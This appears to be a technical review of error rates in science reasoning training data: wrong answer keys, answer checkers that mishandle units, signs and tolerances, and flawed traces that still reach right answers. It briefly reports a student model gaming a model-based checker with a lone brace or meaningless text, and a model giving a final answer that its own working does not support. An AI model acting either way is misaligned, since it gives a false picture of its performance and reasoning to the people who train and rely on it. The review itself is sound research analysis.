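*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) criticises other science datasets for taking answer keys from models or from websites, which now carry a lot of AI-written text. Its alternative, TextbookReasoning, started with 12,800 university-level books. A model extracted questions and answers, and DeepSeek-V3 added missing context and reasoning by referring to the source text. Llama 3.3 70B then removed pairs with contradictory reasoning, missing information or invalid answers. This last step removed 5.1% of the pairs overall, ranging from 2.2% in biology to 6.8% in physics.

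Fan and colleagues found that a student model trained on all of TextbookReasoning did better than those trained on selected parts, and concluded that the dataset has few poor items. But the selected parts were less than half the size of the full set, so the extra data could explain the difference.

MegaScience combines TextbookReasoning with parts of NaturalReasoning and of Nemotron-Science, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) then describes Dr. SCI, a dataset built from MegaScience, NaturalReasoning and two other collections. A wrong answer key in NaturalReasoning can reach Dr. SCI either directly or through MegaScience. Chen and colleagues removed duplicates and reconciled conflicting keys, but if both copies have the same wrong key, they don't conflict, and this check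 misses the error.

*SCP-116K* (Lu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extracted problems and solutions from documents and compared the solutions with traces from two reasoning models. It also describes CAMEL physics, an earlier set of problems and solutions from GPT-4. A dash in the table means that the row's source gives no figure.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the key | Source of the traces | Check | Closest figure to an error rate |
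|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL physics (Lu and colleagues) | 20,000 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | – | – |
| SCP-116K (Lu and colleagues) | 116,756 | Documents | o1-mini and QwQ | Comparison with the extracted solution | 58.4% (o1-mini) and 55.8% (QwQ) of traces agreed with the key |
| NaturalReasoning (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.8 million | Model, from web pages | Llama 3.3 70B | Model judged whether the page supported an answer | 61.9% of 12,349 science traces agreed with the key |
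| WebInstruct-Verified (*General-Reasoner*) | Chosen from about 1 million | Websites | None | Eight attempts per question | – |
| Nemotron-Science (Fan and colleagues) | 708,000 | Models | DeepSeek-R1 | Rejection sampling | – |
| TextbookReasoning (Fan and colleagues) | 652,000 | Textbooks | Textbook solutions reworked by DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% of pairs removed |
| MegaScience (Fan and colleagues) | 1.26 million | Its three source datasets | DeepSeek-V3 and TextbookReasoning | Limit on length | – |
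| PHYSICS (Zheng and colleagues) | 8,284, doubled by translation | Textbooks | Reasoning models | GPT-4o, then experts | – |
| Dr. SCI (Chen and colleagues) | 1,006,701 | Its four source datasets | Several open models | Malformed keys removed, conflicts reconciled | – |

None of the figures in the last column is a rate of wrong keys or wrong traces measured by people. The agreement rates come closest, but each mixes two unknowns. Let $k$ be the share of keys that are right and $a$ the share of traces with right answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, two wrong answers never coincide, and the checker makes no mistakes, then

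$$\text{agreement} = k \times a$$

o1-mini's answers agreed with the SCP-116K answer keys 58.4% of the time. If that rate is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of correct keys, it could mean that the model was right 80% of the time and 73% of the keys were right, or that the model was right only about 61% of the time and 95% of the keys were right.

Filtering by difficulty can also raise the share of wrong keys. Chen and colleagues had a model attempt each question eight times and discarded the 413,000 that it got right every time, because such questions teach a student little. The keys to those questions are also the most likely to be right. If 5% of the roughly 1.42 million keys were wrong before this step, and none of the wrong ones belonged to the discarded questions, the share of wrong keys would rise to 7%. *General-Reasoner* drops questions that the model fails on every attempt,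 and Fan and colleagues drop their lowest-scoring questions from Nemotron-Science. Dr. SCI holds back the hardest questions for later in training.

An independent audit of Dr. SCI would first need access to the dataset. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) uses a public reproduction because the official release was not yet available.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Some audits count errors that don't affect a trace. Xu and colleagues re-annotated 800 of their olympiad problems and found five discrepancies in subject labels and seven errors in difficulty labels. A pendulum problem labeled as optics can still have a correct solution. *Physics-R1* (2026) reports an audit of physics training data for overlap with test questions, which is a separate problem from errors in labels or solutions.

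Even in an audit of correctness, the error rate for answer keys may differ greatly from the rate for reasoning. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark about long real-world conversations, reports both. A judge model disagreed with 7 of 1,533 reference replies (0.46%), and the developers kept five of those seven after reading the source. Yet close to a fifth of the written reasons accompanying the replies were wrong. The benchmark does not cover science, but averaging the two rates would misrepresent both in any field.

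The error rate also depends on which items are counted. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports a manual audit of 150 general reasoning items from the OpenThoughts set of 114,000. Of the 150, 94% had an unambiguous answer key. The developers had already discarded items with several plausible answers, so the unfiltered set was probably worse. For the template-based benchmark, the 324 dropped items would be 16% of the 2,000 that people sampled, or about 5% of the whole collection. The description of the audit does not make clear which figure is right.

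*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) is a set of mathematical problems from wireless engineering. Experts accepted 77.4% of the candidate problems, but the 22.6% they rejected did not necessarily all contain errors. Agreement among five experts on which problems to include had a kappa of 0.164, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a different panel might have rejected quite different problems.

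Error rates from evaluation sets do not apply to training sets either. Evaluation sets are smaller, and experts can sometimes repair them one question at a time. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists first judged whether each problem was well posed and its reference solution correct. For two of the six benchmarks, they repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition or stating a convention. Errors also do different harm in the two settings. A wrong answer key in an evaluation set lowers the score of a model that answers correctly, while one in training data removes good traces or rewards bad answers.

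Test datasets can also become training data. *DuoOPD* (2026) made its own training split of SciKnowEval's second version because, it notes, the official release has only a test collection. It left out duplicate questions with conflicting answers, but that step cannot catch a wrong answer key for a question that appears only once.

A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate of a large training set. If about 5% of the answer keys are wrong, checking 460 randomly chosen questions gives the rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether the dataset has ten thousand questions or a million. At 15 minutes per question, this would take one physicist about three weeks.

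## How does an answer checker decide, and where do units and signs mislead it?

An answer checker can make mistakes even when the answer key is correct. The key to the gas problem is "2.0 kJ", but a right answer can also read "2000 J", "2.0 × 10³ J" or "an increase of two kilojoules". The checker should accept all of these and reject "8.0 kJ", "2.0 J" and "−2.0 kJ". A typical checker extracts the final answer from the trace, normalises its notation, converts its units and compares it with the key. Some checkers then pass doubtful cases to a language model. Each of these steps can cause a false rejection or a false acceptance.

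### Extracting and cleaning the answer

Many developers ask the model to put its final answer in a marked box so that a program can find it. Without a box, the program may have to take the last number in the trace. If the correct answer is 2.0 kJ and the trace ends with "The gas keeps 2.0 kJ of the 5.0 kJ it absorbed", the program extracts 5.0 and rejects a right answer. It would also accept a wrong answer from a trace ending with "The answer is 8.0 kJ, not 2.0 kJ", because it would extract 2.0.

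A checker that reads only the boxed answer can miss a unit error if the unit is written outside the box. When Zheng and colleagues tested models on their PHYSICS dataset, they asked for the number inside the box and the unit outside. Suppose a trace drops the "kilo" from both the pressure and the heat in the gas problem. It gets 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 J instead of 2.0 kJ, which is a thousand times too small, but the box contains 2.0 in both cases.

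The next step removes differences in notation. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 right answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites within their stated scope. Two of them were settings of the same program, Math-Verify from the AI company Hugging Face, and they disagreed on half of all the rewritten answers. In its default setting, Math-Verify accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its failures. One checker accepted all 326 examples in scientific notation, which physics answers often need, and two rejected all of them. Real traces do not contain these variants in the same proportions, so the percentages are not error rates for a real dataset.

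Cleaning up answers too much before comparing them causes a checker to accept wrong ones. A program that ignores capitalisation cannot tell a megawatt (MW) from a milliwatt (mW), which is a billion times smaller. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, met the same problem when checking the genotype AaCCrr against the correct answer, AaCCRr, and added a rule that preserves capitals in such strings. Cleaning can also remove a minus sign. If the program recognises only the keyboard hyphen and deletes the longer minus sign used in typeset text, −2.0 becomes 2.0.

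### Right number, missing or different unit

A program that compares only numbers rejects 2000 J when the answer key says 2.0 kJ. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that rule-based checkers struggle with. Converting both answers to the same unit solves this, but only if both have a unit, because a bare "2.0" could mean joules or kilojoules.

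The table shows the results of applying three simple policies to the gas problem, where the key is "2.0 kJ". Whether a bare number is right depends on the working in the trace.

| Final answer | Right? | Compare numbers only | Convert units, reject bare numbers | Convert units, accept bare numbers that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 J | Yes | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2.0 J | No | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
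| 2.0, after working in kJ | Yes | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| 2.0, after working in J | No | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| 2000, after working in J | Yes | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

No policy grades all five correctly. A checker could also try common conversion factors, and accept a bare 2000 because it is exactly 1000 times the key. That would fix the last row, but it would also accept every slip between joules and kilojoules.

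*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) follows the last policy in the table. It is a four-billion-parameter model trained to check answers with a Python interpreter and a unit converter. Its instructions are to accept a correct number without a unit, such as 16 for 16 km. This avoids many false rejections, since models often leave out a unit that is obvious from the question. But the checker also accepts the bare 2.0 from the trace that dropped the "kilo".

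AutoVerifier has a narrower rule. It accepts a bare number that matches the key only if the question fixes the unit and the trace ends in a single number. Otherwise, a language model decides. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the question asks for a torque in newton metres and the key is 6.79 N·m, so the rule accepts a trace that ends in a bare 6.79. "How much does its internal energy change?" does not fix a unit, so a bare 2.0 would go to the model. If the question asked for the change in kilojoules, the rule would accept 2.0. This seems the better policy for training data, because a developer can name the unit in the question before any teacher answers it.

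The examples used to train a checker can also make it lenient. To train theirs, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write alternative forms of known answers. A sample in their instructions lists 455.1, with no unit, as equivalent to a pressure of about 455,120 pascals. The number is right in kilopascals, but a model that learns from such pairs may learn to overlook a missing factor of 1000.

### When the words carry the sign

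Signs are harder to compare than units, because the sign may be in the words around the number. The gas in our example must give off 2.0 kJ to return to its original internal energy at constant volume. A key that counts absorbed heat as positive would record this as −2.0 kJ. A trace that ends with "the gas gives off 2.0 kJ" is right, but a program that compares 2.0 with −2.0 rejects it. A program that ignores signs would accept that trace, but it would also accept a wrong one that ends with "the gas absorbs 2.0 kJ".

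A checker can also lose a sign when it calls a tool. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the answer key gives the energy of a molecular orbital as 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole, and the answer being checked is −7.00 kJ per mole. CoSineVerifier passed 7.0 to its unit converter instead of −7.0 and got 4.37 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. It correctly rejected the answer because the two numbers are far apart. But if the answer had been −8.78 kJ per mole, dropping the sign in the same way would have made it match the key.

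A checker can also miss a sign error when it compares two formulas by putting numbers into both and seeing whether the results agree. For a velocity $v$, the expressions $v$ and $\sqrt{v^2}$ are equal when $v$ is positive but have opposite signs when $v$ is negative. A program that tries only positive numbers would therefore accept the speed, $\sqrt{v^2}$, when the correct answer is the velocity, $v$.

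### How close is close enough?

Numerical answers rarely match digit for digit, so checkers allow some difference. With a relative tolerance $\tau$, a checker accepts the answer $a$ for the key $k$ if

$$|a - k| \le \tau\,|k|$$

One of the checkers Xin tested uses a tolerance of $\tau = 10^{-4}$, or 0.01%. One problem in PHYSICS asks how thick a material must be to halve the intensity of light, and its key is 2.1661 cm. A trace that rounds this to 2.17 cm is off by 0.18%, so this tolerance would reject it. The same tolerance accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin changed whole-number answers by one and found that this checker rejected every altered answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. These acceptances made up 16% of the 1,287 cases. The other three checkers accepted none.

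Whether a checker should accept 10,001 when the key is 10,000 depends on the quantity. A physicist would accept 10,001 J for 10,000 J, but if the question asks for the number of ways to arrange some particles, 10,001 is wrong. The checker needs more information than the two numbers to distinguish these cases.

Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places fails in a different way. Feng and colleagues instruct CoSineVerifier to accept answers that agree after rounding to two decimals. SciKnowEval's answer key gave a plasma density of 4.02 × 10⁻²⁷ kg/m³, but the correct value was 4.02 × 10⁻⁸ kg/m³. Both round to 0.00, so a program applying this rule would treat them as equal, though a language model might not.

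A loose tolerance can also accept an answer derived from incorrect physics. In another CoSineVerifier example, a block slides down a movable wedge with a hundred times its mass, and the answer key gives about 3.443 seconds. The trace leaves out how the block and wedge push on each other as they accelerate, and reaches an expression that evaluates to 3.456 seconds. It then simplifies this incorrectly to a formula that gives 4.887 seconds, which CoSineVerifier calculated and rejected. Without the second mistake, the answer would have been 0.4% from the key, and a checker with a 1% tolerance would have accepted it.

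Sometimes the question determines whether an approximation is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues compare 1 + 3.14 with 1 + π. Answering 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, but can be fine in an applied problem where rounding π is normal.

A checker has more chances to make a mistake when an answer has several parts. Suppose the gas problem asks for both the work and the change in internal energy, and the key is "3.0 kJ, 2.0 kJ". A checker that ignores order accepts a trace that swaps the two values, while one that requires the key's order may reject a correct trace that answers the second part first. CoSineVerifier requires every part to match and allows any order unless the question specifies one. If each correct part has an independent 95% chance of passing, a correct four-part answer passes 81% of the time.

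### Passing the hard cases to a model

Zheng and colleagues combined rules and a language model in their checker for PHYSICS. The checker first applies rules based on Math-Verify, with added unit conversions, and counts any answer they accept as correct. If the rules reject an answer, a language model trained on physics answers determines whether it is correct.

On about 2,200 pairs of answers, some equivalent and some not, the rules alone judged 38.62% correctly and the combination judged 95.92% correctly. GPT-4o wrote the variants and people reviewed them. The researchers chose physics questions that cause trouble with units and simplification, and nearly half the pairs come from mathematics, so neither figure measures how well the checker does on ordinary physics traces.

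The rules' score is also puzzling. The set has 1,172 equivalent pairs and 1,066 that are not equivalent, so a checker that rejected everything would score 47.6%. The combined checker accepts every answer that the rules accept, and Zheng and colleagues report that it wrongly accepted only one. The rules therefore wrongly accepted at most one, so they should also have scored at least 47.6%. Perhaps pairs that the rules could not read counted as errors even when the right verdict was "not equivalent".

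The combined score corresponds to about 91 wrong verdicts. If all but one were false rejections, the checker accepted about 92% of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones. The single false acceptance was 1.5 A, an electric current, when the correct answer was a thickness of 2.1661 cm. The false rejections included "4/5, −1/2" when the correct answer was "0.8 s, −0.5 cm", and 1,000,000 kHz when the correct multiple-choice option read 10⁹ Hz.

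The checker would probably accept small slips more than 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o was told to write wrong answers with completely wrong values and units, which are easier to reject than an answer that differs from the key only in a unit prefix or a sign.

The score was 58.58% with GPT-4o as the second stage and 83.34% with xVerify, a model trained to check mathematics answers. Further training on 918 pairs, mostly about physics, added the remaining 12.58 points. The researchers made those pairs in the same way as the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with GPT-4o's variants.

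Comparing answers more accurately does not help if the answer key is wrong. Zheng and colleagues give an example about an expanding gas, in which their checker accepted an answer that other checkers had misjudged. The initial volume is 2ω litres, the work is 1000α joules, and the key multiplies the work by 10⁶/(2 ln 3) to get the initial pressure. For a pressure in pascals, the factor should be 10³/(2 ln 3), because a litre is a thousandth of a cubic metre, so both the key and the accepted answer are a thousand times too large.

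AutoVerifier sends fewer cases to a model. Zhao and colleagues ran a checker on 5,000 examples, grouped its recurring errors, and had GPT-5.5 turn them into small programs that return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". They kept a program only if it caused no new errors on the 5,000 examples. On four test sets totaling 8,295 items, the programs decided 32% of the cases and always matched the official label, while GPT-5.4-Mini decided the rest.

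SCI-VerifyBench, the most relevant of the four, has 2,500 items in science and mathematics. According to *SCI-Verifier* (2025), models produced some of the answers by solving questions and wrote equivalent forms of others, with different instructions for each subject. Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 60.3% of the items, CoSineVerifier on 89.7% and AutoVerifier on 89.9%. The last two differ by only about five items.

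Some of the remaining 10% may not be checker errors. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases, drawn from the four test sets, in which AutoVerifier's verdict differed from the label. They attributed 53 to ambiguous questions or doubtful labels, and 27 to the checker. They were judging their own system, though without seeing which rule was involved.

### How often checkers err

A checker's accuracy combines two rates that affect a dataset differently: the share of right answers it accepts, $r$, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, $f$. When $r$ is low, the checker discards good traces, and when $f$ is high, it keeps bad ones. Many studies call $r$ "recall" and report it with "precision", the share of accepted answers that are right.

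Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. They conclude that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models lean towards accepting wrong ones. In mathematics, they report that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

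Huang and colleagues got these figures by running three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The science questions come from *General-Reasoner*'s dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as finance.

| Checker | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general science | Precision, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
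| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts by comparing each answer with the key, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (kappa = 0.93). The low recall in science is therefore probably real, which means these rules would discard roughly half of the right answers or more. Huang and colleagues also found that recall in mathematics was lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to write in a standard form.

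The review also cites *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which audited 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had rejected. The responses came from a seven-billion-parameter model that attempted each of more than 250,000 problems four times and put its final answers in boxes. Two language models re-examined the rejected responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were right. The most common causes of the mistaken rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting and notation.

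The 38.5% is a share of the responses the checker rejected, although the summary of the *TinyV* study describes it as a share of all the model's responses. If nearly all of the roughly one million responses had a boxed answer, the checker accepted about 774,000. Assuming those were right, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 right answers, or about 10%. This agrees well with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured in mathematics.

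There is less evidence on $f$. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on a standard mathematics test in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Other models accept far fewer wrong answers. One in their review accepted only 2.0% of them, but it rejected 39.2% of the right answers. None of these rates is specific to unit or sign slips.

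### What remains after filtering

How many wrong answers survive depends on the teacher as well as the checker. Suppose a teacher writes $N$ traces and a share $p$ of them end in the right answer. The checker accepts $Npr$ right traces and $N(1-p)f$ wrong ones. The share of wrong answers among the traces it keeps is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.7$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, a checker given 10,000 traces accepts 6,300 of the 7,000 right ones and 30 of the 3,000 wrong ones. It rejects the other 700 right traces. About 0.5% of the 6,330 accepted traces end in a wrong answer.

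The table changes one part of this example at a time. The third row uses Math-Verify's recall on general science, and the last row uses the language model that accepted a third of wrong answers.

| Case | $p$ | $r$ | $f$ | Traces kept | Wrong answers kept | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6,330 | 30 (0.5%) | 700 |
| Much harder problems | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1,880 | 80 (4.3%) | 200 |
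| Rules that miss half the right answers | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 3,320 | 30 (0.9%) | 3,710 |
| Lenient language model | 0.7 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 6,874 | 1,008 (14.7%) | 1,134 |

The same checker has lower precision on harder problems because more of the traces are wrong. With $p = 0.2$, wrong traces outnumber right ones four to one, so a 1% false acceptance rate leaves about nine times as large a share of wrong traces in the filtered set as on the easier problems. Precision measured on easy problems therefore overstates precision on hard ones.

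Zheng and colleagues use a model to check the answers that the rules reject. This can only add acceptances, so it raises both $r$ and $f$. Huang and colleagues tried this with a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. It accepted 59% of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. If the same rates held for the 3,670 rejected traces in the starting example, the model would accept about 413 right traces and 110 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers among all accepted traces would rise from 0.5% to 2.0%. Whether the model is worth adding depends on how much a wrong trace harms the student and how much an extra right one helps.

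The formula also assumes that $f$ stays fixed. That is reasonable for rejection sampling, where the teacher writes its traces without feedback from the checker. In reinforcement learning, the student trains on the checker's verdicts and can learn to exploit its mistakes, so $f$ can change. Huang and colleagues found that a student learned to earn the reward from a model-based checker by writing a single opening brace or a long run of meaningless text.

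A developer cannot estimate $f$ from the verdicts alone, since a false acceptance looks the same as a true one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during reinforcement learning is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They use separate audits of correctness instead. For a filtered dataset, an expert could check 300 randomly chosen traces from those the checker accepted. If all 300 answers are right, the share of wrong answers in the dataset is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

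False rejections are easier to find, because a developer can look through the rejected traces, but they tend to cluster on certain problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight attempts at each problem, in which a checker's errors on the same problem were clearly correlated. If the rules cannot parse one correct answer in joules, they will probably reject the next one too. Sampling more traces may not help, and the filtered set can lose a problem entirely even though the teacher solved it every time. Problems with units, several parts or long formulas are most at risk, so a poor checker can leave a science dataset with too few of them.

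## What errors remain when the final answer is right?

Suppose every answer key is right and the checker never makes a mistake. It would still keep the following trace for the gas problem. The gas absorbs 5.0 kJ of heat. The work done by the gas is −3.0 kJ. The change in internal energy is the heat plus the work:

$$\Delta U = 5.0 + (-3.0) = 2.0\ \text{kJ}$$

The answer is right only because two mistakes cancel. The gas pushes the piston outwards, so the work it does is +3.0 kJ, and the formula should subtract that work. Changing "by" to "on" would make both lines correct in the chemists' convention, so a grader could count one slip or two. Either way, the trace trains the student model to put a minus sign on the work done by an expanding gas. The checker would have rejected the trace if the question had also asked for the work.

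### How a false step can end in a true answer

A wrong sign can disappear when the solution squares it. The stone from the ledge lands at 20 m/s even in the trace that throws it downward, because launch velocities of 10 m/s and −10 m/s both give v² = v₀² + 2gh = 100 + 300 = 400. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-level case in which a model put a wrong factor into both halves of a calculation. The stray part could only be +1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1 and left the result unchanged.

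Checkers that allow for rounding miss slips smaller than their tolerance. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that evaluates 0.92979 to the power 2/3 as 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. If the final answer is proportional to this number, it will be off by 0.04%, and a checker that allows 0.2% will accept it.

Some questions ask for much less than the working contains, so flawed working can reach the right answer by luck. One of the problems that Yeadon and colleagues used asks how many of a system's characteristic values lie below 14. A model wrongly wrote that these values come in equal pairs. Two of the supposedly equal values are really about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. Another question asks, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" on the grounds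 that the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason. Multiple-choice options can also hide errors. If the gas problem offered 2.0, 5.0, 8.0 and 11.0 kJ, a model that miscalculated 2.6 kJ could pick the nearest option.

A model may also reproduce the answer from its training data and write working that only appears to lead to it. In the olympiad problem about electrons, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a plausible final answer of 1.3 electronvolts, although its working gave about −6,400. If it had written the reference answer, 2.90, an answer check would have passed the trace despite the wrong radius.

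The extreme case is a solution written by a model that was given the correct answer as a hint, like the second attempts in *STaR*. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation. They left the hint out of the training example, so the solution looked unaided. The method extends training to questions the model cannot yet solve, but a matching answer is poor evidence that the reasoning is sound when the model already had the answer.

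Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, use a similar method to train a model on questions about images. If all eight attempts at a question fail, a judge with a full reference solution writes a report on the mistakes, and the model tries again using the report. The researchers remove the report before training. Unlike *STaR*, *ContextRL* has the judge compare the new attempt with the full solution and keeps it only if the reasoning passes as well as the answer.

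The share of flawed traces left after an answer check depends on how often flawed traces reach the right answer. Suppose 60 of a teacher's 100 traces are sound and end correctly. If one in ten of the other 40 also reaches the right answer, 4 of the 64 accepted traces are flawed, or 6%. If one in four does, as with random guessing among four options, the share is 14%. If the teacher copies the correct answer every time, the check removes nothing and the share is 40%.

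### Wrong arithmetic in engineering solutions

Counting such errors requires knowing the correct result of each step. Gull and colleagues obtained these results by writing engineering problems as programs. Each of their 150 templates draws realistic numbers, calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity, and writes out a question and a reference solution. The templates cover chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Eleven models answered 15 versions of each template, for a total of 24,750 responses.

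An error in a template would recur in every version, so three experts in each branch reviewed its 30 templates, mixed with four that contained deliberate defects, such as a flipped sign or a conversion from kilopascals to pascals by a factor of 100. Every expert rejected all four. Language models were less effective reviewers. In the first round, a screen of three models passed 147 templates, and a majority of the expert panel rejected 15 of them.

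A program compares each final answer with the correct value. It accepts a model's number $\hat{y}$ for the correct value $y$ if, for some conversion factor $c$,

$$|c\,\hat{y} - y| \le \max\big(0.002\,|y|,\ \min(c\,u(\hat{y}),\ 0.01\,|y|),\ u(y)\big)$$

Here $u$ is one unit in a number's last displayed digit, and $c$ comes from a fixed list that includes 1, 60, 1000 and their inverses. The program tries every factor, whatever unit the model wrote, and ignores the sign. For the gas problem, it would accept 2000 J and anything from 1.9 to 2.1 kJ, and reject 8.0 kJ. It would also wrongly accept 2.0 J and −2.0 kJ.

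The lenient rule ignores signs because engineers may report the same beam deflection as positive or negative. Gull and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which accepts a conversion factor only if the written unit allows it and a different sign only if the sign is a matter of convention. With this and several other changes, no model's score moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. The lenient rule therefore has little net effect on the scores, but it makes the benchmark poorly suited to finding sign and unit slips in final answers.

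A second program checks the working. It redoes each calculation it can parse, using the numbers printed there, and flags any result that is not a correct rounding of the recalculated value. It flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it parsed in the reference solutions. The table gives its results for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Final-answer score | Right answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations read per response |
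|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

Qwen3-235B has the highest flag rate of the eleven models, at 23.2%. It shows about twice as many calculations as Claude Sonnet 5, which is enough to explain the gap between those two. That does not explain why Claude Sonnet 5's flag rate is over twenty times that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when their scores are almost identical. Judged only by their final answers, these two models would seem about equally good as teachers, but Claude Sonnet 5 would pass far more wrong arithmetic on to a student model.

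An expert examined 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 (90.5%) as real errors. A mechanical test attributed only 12 of the 3,077 flags on right answers to the model calculating with more digits than it printed, which can make a correct result look wrong.

The checks miss more than half of the flawed steps in responses with right answers. In a separate study, 15 experts labelled every step of 300 responses from five other models. The arithmetic program and a language model that judged the remaining steps together found 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked in right-answer responses. The final version of the arithmetic program found 43% by itself, more than the combined figure, which uses flags recorded when the researchers first scored the study.

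The programs also check only the solution that a model presents, not the separate reasoning text that some models produce first. Distilled datasets often include that text, which is much longer and so probably contains more slips, including some that the model corrects before presenting a solution. Reasoning improves the presented arithmetic. When Gull and colleagues turned reasoning on for GPT-5.4, the share of its right answers that were flagged fell from 11.7% to 2.7%.

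Of the 178 flawed steps behind right answers in the experts' study, 175 were calculation slips. Because mistakes of principle were so rare, the researchers planted 60 of them by misstating a rule without changing any number. For example, the hydraulic radius of a channel is the flow area divided by the length of the wetted edge, R = A/P. The altered step gives R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m, but 6.48 is still the area, so the arithmetic and the answer are right. The programs caught none of the 60. Four language models caught between 13% and 37%, although they caught at least 72% of planted one-digit slips. The gas trace at the start of this section would probably be just as hard to catch, because its arithmetic, 5.0 + (−3.0) = 2.0, is also correct.

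Gull and colleagues also had three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. By majority vote, the experts attributed 87 to calculation errors, 23 to a wrong formula or principle, 13 to a wrong setup or assumption, and three to invented values or equations. They judged that seven were not errors. Only four were sign errors and none were unit errors, partly because the matching rule counts an answer as right if it is wrong only in its sign or only by a factor of 1000, which kept such answers out of the sample. The wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still included 46 to 59% of the intermediate values in the reference solutions.

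### False steps in hard physics

Yeadon and colleagues used both physicists and models to look for every kind of false statement, including misstated rules. They selected 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public set of 2,500 very hard questions. The selected questions require several steps and have exact answers rather than multiple-choice options. For 16 of the 99 (16%), the answer key was wrong or made no physical sense. That share is within the range of 12.5 to 27.2% for the physics training questions in SciKnowEval, although experts had written and reviewed *Humanity's Last Exam* with much more care.

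After a pilot study and further exclusions, 79 questions remained, 14 of them with a corrected answer key. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 83 ended in a wrong answer and 154 in a right one. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a real error.

The researchers counted as an error any false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the trace's own earlier steps, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. They did not count a missing derivation, or an abandoned approach if every statement in it was true.

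It was difficult to decide which traces met this definition. Physicists labelled 174 of the traces, and two language models debated all of them. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the traces that both covered. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and he set the labels for 16 of the 24 traces that had a right answer but contained an error. With only 24 such traces, the true rate for similar problems could easily be 11% or 22%. The labellers also had access to the right answers, which may have made them less suspicious of traces that matched.

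### What a judge gains from the answer key

A developer who wants to remove traces that contain errors but reach the right answer might give a language model the answer key and ask it to read each trace. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight models. Each model looked for the first false step in every trace, once without the key and once with the corrected key, which it was told was known to be correct.

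With the answer key, the judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong final answers. On traces that contained errors but reached the right answer, their detection rate fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so the study does not show that the key either helped or hurt with these traces. The instructions had warned the judges that a correct answer can follow a false step.

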